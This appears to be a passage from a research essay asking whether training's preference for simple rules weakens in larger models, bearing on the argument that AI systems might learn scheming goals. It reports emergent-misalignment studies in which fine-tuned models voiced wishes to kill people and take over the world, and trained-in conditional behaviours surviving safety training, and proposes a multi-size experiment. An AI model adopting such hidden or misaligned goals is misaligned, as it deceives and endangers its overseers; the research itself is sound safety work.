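They describe a task in which a network classifies images of digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the answer, but its colour is correlated with it. The edge of each image carries a watermark from a bank of random patterns, and a network that memorizes the patterns can predict the labels even better. Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves: suppose the rule for colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per example, the rule for shape takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.05, and a rule that uses everything takes 100,000 bits and wastes none.

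| Training examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | Rule that uses everything | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 10,500 bits | 100,000 bits | Colour |
| 100,000 | 30,100 bits | 15,000 bits | 100,000 bits | Shape |
| 10 million | 3,000,100 bits | 510,000 bits | 100,000 bits | Everything |

The learner switches from colour to shape at 39,600 examples, where the 0.25 bits the shape rule saves on each example add up to its 9,900 extra bits. At 1.8 million examples, it switches again, from shape to memorized watermarks. More data therefore helps at first, by moving the learner off a crude shortcut, but later does harm, because the watermarks may not appear outside the training data. Marty and colleagues report that real networks relied on features in the order this theory predicts.

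If two rules fit the data equally well, the shorter one wins no matter how much data there is, just as the simpler solution does in the free-energy formula from singular learning theory. If a schemer behaved exactly like a model with the intended goal, the two would fit equally well, and only simplicity would decide between them. If scheming instead made the fit worse by 0.001 bits per example, 50,000 examples would cancel a 50-bit advantage in simplicity.

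Bombari and Mondelli found an effect in the same direction, but in their analysis it arises because the implicit term in the effective penalty shrinks as data increase. In both formulas, enlarging the dataset has a different effect from enlarging the network.

### Ways to misread a comparison of sizes

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the effects of size and data are easy to confuse. In the invented example, suppose a small network trains on 10,000 images and learns colour, while one ten times as large trains on 100,000 and learns shape. The preference for simple rules would seem to fade with size, even though the extra data caused the whole change. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the dataset fixed while they varied the width.

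A larger model may also start with better features, just as it may have a better concept of what its developers want. The length of a rule in the formula depends on the learner, and a pretrained network that already recognizes digits needs far fewer bits for the shape rule. If that rule took 1,000 bits instead of 10,000, the switch from colour to shape would come at 3,600 examples. The network would seem less biased toward simple rules, but only because the complex rule had become shorter, not because its preference for short descriptions had changed. This is probably part of why larger pretrained models do better on Waterbirds.

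The studies also measure simplicity in different ways, so a rule can be complex by one measure and simple by another. A rule with 101 alternating bands needs 100 straight pieces, which makes it very complex by Shah and colleagues' definition. As a program, it is hardly longer than a rule with five bands, because only the number changes. By contrast, a bank of 100 random 28-pixel watermark patterns takes up to 2,800 bits to describe, but a single hidden unit can recognize any one of them. A network that avoids many-banded rules at every size might still easily learn long lists of patterns.

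The simplicity argument for scheming depends on how long a goal's description is, given the concepts the model already has. None of the measures above quite matches this length. The number of straight pieces is probably the furthest from it, and the rule lengths of Marty and colleagues are the closest, because they depend on what the learner already knows.

A better test of size would keep the data fixed, train every network to the same loss, and check that each one can learn either rule on its own. It would also use a dataset on which networks of one size split about evenly between the two rules, so that widening the networks could shift the split in either direction. The synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues would suit this test because the experimenter can set the share of exceptions and the noise in each feature.

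## Test the question on goals in language models

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on examples of harmful medical advice. At least two dispositions fit these examples: giving harmful answers only to medical questions, and giving them to questions of every kind. The general disposition is arguably simpler because it has no condition, and models sometimes learn it. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In answers to unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is probably the closest existing case to a contest between a simple and a complex goal in a language model.

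### Narrow and general misalignment

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two dispositions and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. We would expect this from simplicity pressure if the general solution is the simpler one. A preference for small weights favours solutions that need only a small change to the weights, and counting parameter settings favours solutions that still work after the weights move a little.

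Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, and varied how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference in behavior shrank as they sampled more answers. The search covered one model and one dataset, but it suggests that training on such examples doesn't easily produce the narrow disposition.

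Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentence openings, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The gap in scores between the secure and insecure versions correlated with model size (r = 0.67). With reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation was 0.90. For code, the gap was 3.7 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and close to zero in the smallest ones.

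If the general disposition is simpler, these results are the opposite of what we would expect from a simplicity pressure that weakens as models grow. But the correlation for code comes mainly from a few models above 200 billion parameters, and the models belong to different families. Schreiber and Goldstein also set the learning rate separately for each model, which could greatly affect the results. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 98% of its performance on the task.

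The order of learning also fits poorly with the idea that training prefers the general disposition. In the code runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before any misalignment was detectable. If training had favoured general harmfulness from the start, misalignment should have appeared while the models were learning the task. In the medical advice runs, misalignment appeared early, but the training examples were close to the test questions about harm.

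Behaviour can also spread further simply because a model has learned it more thoroughly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one domain, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice there and in other domains. For each pair of domains, the rates roughly followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

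Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the trained domain does so 31% of the time in the other. If a larger model reaches 84% in the trained domain, its rate in the other rises to 54%, even though α and β are unchanged. To see whether size changes how far a behaviour spreads, we therefore have to compare models that have learned it equally well.

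The five models followed approximately the same line, with some exceptions, but they span only a twofold range of sizes, so the results on weight decay are more informative. If the behaviour spread because the general disposition needs smaller weights, stronger decay should make it spread further. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the slope differed by at most 0.13 between decay settings. Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, so the choice of which parameters to train had a larger effect than the strength of weight decay.

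Other explanations of the spread don't involve simplicity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.73. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as program code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The rule "be harmful everywhere" is equally short in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference.

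Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the same behaviours under 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's question. The further a prompt was from the model's default persona, the less the behaviour learned under it tended to spread to other prompts. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the learned behaviour was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

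### Larger models and shared categories

An experiment with invented facts points in the opposite direction from Schreiber and Goldstein's. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree, in which entities on the same branch shared properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the continued pretraining data of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mentioned one property with only one entity, and tested whether the models extended it to that entity's closest relative more readily than they extended properties from other branches.

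Larger models trained on the same data showed this preference less strongly and memorized the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model can't store every fact quickly enough, so it benefits from representing the entities by their categories. This would fit the view that spare capacity weakens the pressure toward simplicity.

But the two solutions don't fit the text equally well. The relative's name appeared many times in training and the test property never followed it, so a model reduces its loss by making that combination unlikely. Larger models may have generalized less partly because they fitted the text more closely. More pretraining, by contrast, strengthened generalization by category.

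### What thirteen parameters can change

Fine-tuning can change a pretrained model's behaviour by adjusting very few numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few with the formula

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is a short list of adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random transformation that spreads those numbers over the whole network. They looked for the shortest list that gave 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed about 200 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. Across more than a dozen models, larger ones generally needed fewer, although their developers had also pretrained them in different ways.

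*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, using RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K maths problems while adjusting only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total. The model then answered about 91% of the problems correctly. How much it improved is less clear, because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. On six sets of maths problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

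In tests by Morris and colleagues, which covered only mathematics, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

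Like the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found, these results make it more plausible that a short pointer can specify a goal. But they show only that a change takes few parameters once the model has learned most of what it needs in pretraining. They don't show that complex goals need no more parameters than simple ones.

Suppose a simple goal requires setting 10 parameters to particular values, a complex goal requires setting 13, and both fit the training data equally well. Under the free-energy formula for Bayesian sampling, the simple goal is n^(3/2) times as probable as the complex one, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it is a million times as probable.

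To see how such a difference changes with size, we need two tasks and models of at least two sizes. Aghajanyan and colleagues report results for small and large versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each version needed to recognize paraphrased sentences and to recognize questions with the same meaning.

| Model | Paraphrased sentences | Matching questions | Difference |
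|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 6,422 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 163 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 567 |

In both families, each task needed fewer numbers in the larger model. The difference between the tasks almost disappeared in BERT but grew in RoBERTa. One task had about 3,700 training examples and the other had 363,000, so the differences don't reflect complexity alone. Still, the table shows that the difference between two tasks can grow even when both need fewer numbers.

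Aghajanyan and colleagues also followed one model through pretraining. The number of parameters needed for each task fell as pretraining continued, but easier tasks consistently needed fewer than harder ones. Similarly, a complex goal could become easy to learn while a simple goal remains easier.

### Conditional behaviour in small and large models

Hubinger has observed that safety training removed a deliberately trained-in conditional behaviour from small models but not from large ones. A conditional behaviour is more complex than an unconditional one, so this could be a sign that simplicity pressure weakens as models get larger.

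There are several other explanations. A larger model may be better at recognizing when the condition holds. If safety training never includes that condition, it does little to change the model's behaviour there. A small model that confuses cases where the condition holds with cases where it doesn't would lose the behaviour in both. Larger models may also have learned the behaviour more thoroughly before safety training, or changed less during it because of a lower learning rate.

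Even without these complications, removing a behaviour is different from choosing between two solutions. The developers had already trained the behaviour into the models, so its persistence is evidence about how hard it is for training to leave that solution, but not about whether training would have found it without their help.

### A test across five model sizes

A direct test would train language models of different sizes on data that fit both a simple and a complex goal, then check which goal each model learns.

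1. **Choose the models.** Take one family of language models in at least five sizes, such as 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 and 50 billion parameters. All of them should have the same basic architecture and the same pretraining text in the same order.

2. **Write data that fit two goals.** The model acts as a purchasing agent and chooses between two products. The simple goal is to get the heavier product, and the complex goal is to buy from suppliers on an approved list. In every training example, the heavier product comes from an approved supplier and the lighter one doesn't, so both goals recommend the same choice. Neither goal involves scheming, which lets the test isolate the claim that training favours simple goals.

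3. **Vary the complexity by known amounts.** Number the suppliers from 1 to 96 and divide them into equal blocks of neighbours. A coin toss for each block decides whether its suppliers go on the approved list. With 8, 16, 24 or 32 blocks, the list takes about 8, 16, 24 or 32 bits to specify. The instruction to check the list is the same each time.

4. **Train to the same loss.** As in the experiments on competing features, first check that every model can learn each goal on its own. Then train each model on the shared data, updating all its layers, and stop when it reaches a fixed training loss. Repeat this about 100 times for each list and model size, with different random seeds.

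5. **Use new cases to tell the goals apart.** In these cases, the heavier product comes from an unapproved supplier. Some should require actions that never appeared in training, such as cancelling an order or writing to a colleague. A model that has only learned which product to name may not pursue either goal in these cases. Classify each run by the goal it follows in most cases, and report separately how many follow neither.

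6. **Calculate the penalty per bit.** For each model size, fit the line

ln(runs with the simple goal / runs with the complex goal) = a + b × length of the list in bits

The left side is the log-odds of the simple goal, and the slope b is the penalty on each extra bit of complexity. The intercept a covers everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as how prominently the product descriptions mention weight. The slope would be ln 2, or about 0.69, if each extra bit halved a goal's chances, and zero if complexity carried no penalty.

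This method also avoids part of the problem of choosing a programming language to measure complexity. Switching to a language that adds the same number of bits to every list would change a but not b.

### How the results could look

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of runs that learn the simple goal in the smallest model, and two possible percentages for the largest model.

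| Model | 8 bits | 16 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 0.10 |
| 50 billion parameters, penalty persists | 10% | 20% | 35% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 50 billion parameters, penalty fades | 44% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 0.02 |

In the smallest model, the log-odds rise from −1.2 with the 8-bit list to 1.2 with the 32-bit list, an average of 0.10 per bit.

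Researchers would need several lists because the win rate at a single length can't show whether the penalty has weakened. In the 32-bit column, the simple goal wins 77% of the time in the small model and about 55% in both versions of the large one. Yet in the first version, each extra bit matters as much as it did in the small model, so the penalty has not weakened. The simple goal wins less often there only because something else favours the complex goal at every length. Perhaps the larger model detects supplier numbers more easily.

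The difference between these slopes would matter for the pointer. If the penalty per bit stayed the same, a 50-bit difference would favour the simple goal by about 148 to one (e⁵) with a slope of 0.10, but by only 2.7 to one with a slope of 0.02.

With 100 runs for each list, the standard error of a slope would be about 0.012, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.10 from one of 0.02 easily. The test would take 2,000 runs in total. Using 25 runs for each list would cut the total to 500 but double the standard error. If the slope were close to 0.69, the longest lists would almost never win, and the researchers would need lists that differed by only a few bits.

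Results from all five sizes would show the shape of any decline in the penalty. If the slopes were 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the penalty would fall by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in size. If they fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and then levelled off, extrapolating from the smaller models would wrongly suggest that the penalty eventually disappears.

### Controls

The arbitrary supplier list limits how much better concepts can help larger models, because they can't learn from pretraining which suppliers are on it. But an intended goal would probably use concepts from pretraining, so a second series of tests should use goals such as buying comfortable products or products with a wabi-sabi quality.

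Nobody knows in advance how many bits these goals take. Researchers could estimate this separately for each model by training it on one goal at a time, with more and more adjustable parameters, until it learns the goal. A goal might take 40 parameters in a small model and 15 in a large one. If the slope falls as models grow when researchers use the small model's measurements for every size, but stays level when they use each model's own, then the larger models' better concepts explain the fall.

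As another check, researchers could estimate the local learning coefficient in networks trained on each supplier list alone. *Patterning* (2026) also treats this coefficient as a measure of a solution's complexity. If it were no higher for a large network trained on the 32-bit list than for one trained on the 8-bit list, the extra bits might not be constraining any more of the weights.

Researchers also need to separate model size from pretraining data. If all five models train on a trillion tokens, the smallest gets 2,000 tokens per parameter and the largest only 20, so both size and spare capacity change. To hold the ratio at 20, researchers would stop pretraining the smallest model at 10 billion tokens. They would need to complete the learning-rate schedule for each shorter run, since an unfinished model may differ from a finished one in other ways. Running the test once with the same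 total data and once with the same data per parameter would show whether size or spare capacity matters.

The learning rate is harder to control, because the best rate often changes with size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used lower rates for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with 7 to 20 billion, and seven passes through the emergent-misalignment data instead of two. The test should include several rates at every size, with enough overlap to compare small and large models at the same rate. It should also compare them at their own best rates, since the same rate may be low for one model and too high for another.

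Researchers should run the test without weight decay and at several strengths of weight decay. The earlier calculation for SGD gave a turning angle of √(2ηλ) per update for weights before a normalization step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If the larger model trains at a tenth of the learning rate with the same decay, its weights turn about a third as far per update. Keeping ηλ fixed removes this difference, at least in that simplified case. For Adam, researchers would have to measure how far the weights move.

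Equal training loss matters because a large model may be better at carrying out one of the solutions. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters came to prefer different answer formats after the same pretraining mixture and RL. The smaller models may have relied on simple, code-like answers, while the larger ones could solve more problems in ordinary language. This could look like a weaker preference for simplicity even if the larger models were just using the format that worked best.

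The new cases should also match the training examples in length, format and system prompt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. In the purchasing test, both goals share the same training examples, so such differences can't favour one goal during training. They could still affect results on the new cases if, for example, only the difficult choices had long descriptions.

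### What each result would mean

| Result as models grow | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The slope stays positive and level | The penalty on complex goals persists over the sizes tested |
| The slope falls toward zero, even with equal data per parameter and each model's own measure of complexity | The penalty fades with size, and neither better concepts nor less data per parameter explains it |
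| The slope falls with equal total data but stays level with equal data per parameter | The penalty depends on how large the network is compared with its pretraining data |
| The slope stays positive with weight decay but is near zero without it | The penalty comes mainly from keeping the weights small |
| The slope rises | Larger models have a stronger preference for simple goals |
| The slope is near zero at every size | Training has little preference for simple goals of this kind, even in small models |

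The results might differ between the supplier lists and the existing concepts. If the slope were positive for the lists but zero for existing concepts, training would penalize a complicated goal that the model had to learn from scratch, but not a pointer to a concept it already had. The simplicity argument would then be weak for any intended goal that large models understand well. The opposite result would be harder to explain, and the first step would be to check the estimates of the concepts' complexity for errors.

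The same set-up could measure how much extra loss offsets the penalty. Researchers would add examples in which only the complex goal leads to the right choice, and count how many make the two goals equally common. In the invented results for the smallest model, the log-odds of the simple goal were 1.2 with the 32-bit list. Under Bayesian sampling, a total advantage of 1.2 nats for the complex goal over the whole dataset would cancel this, and a single example that the simple goal gets badly wrong could be enough. Real training might need many more such examples, especially in large networks, which could memorize the exceptions and keep the simple goal.
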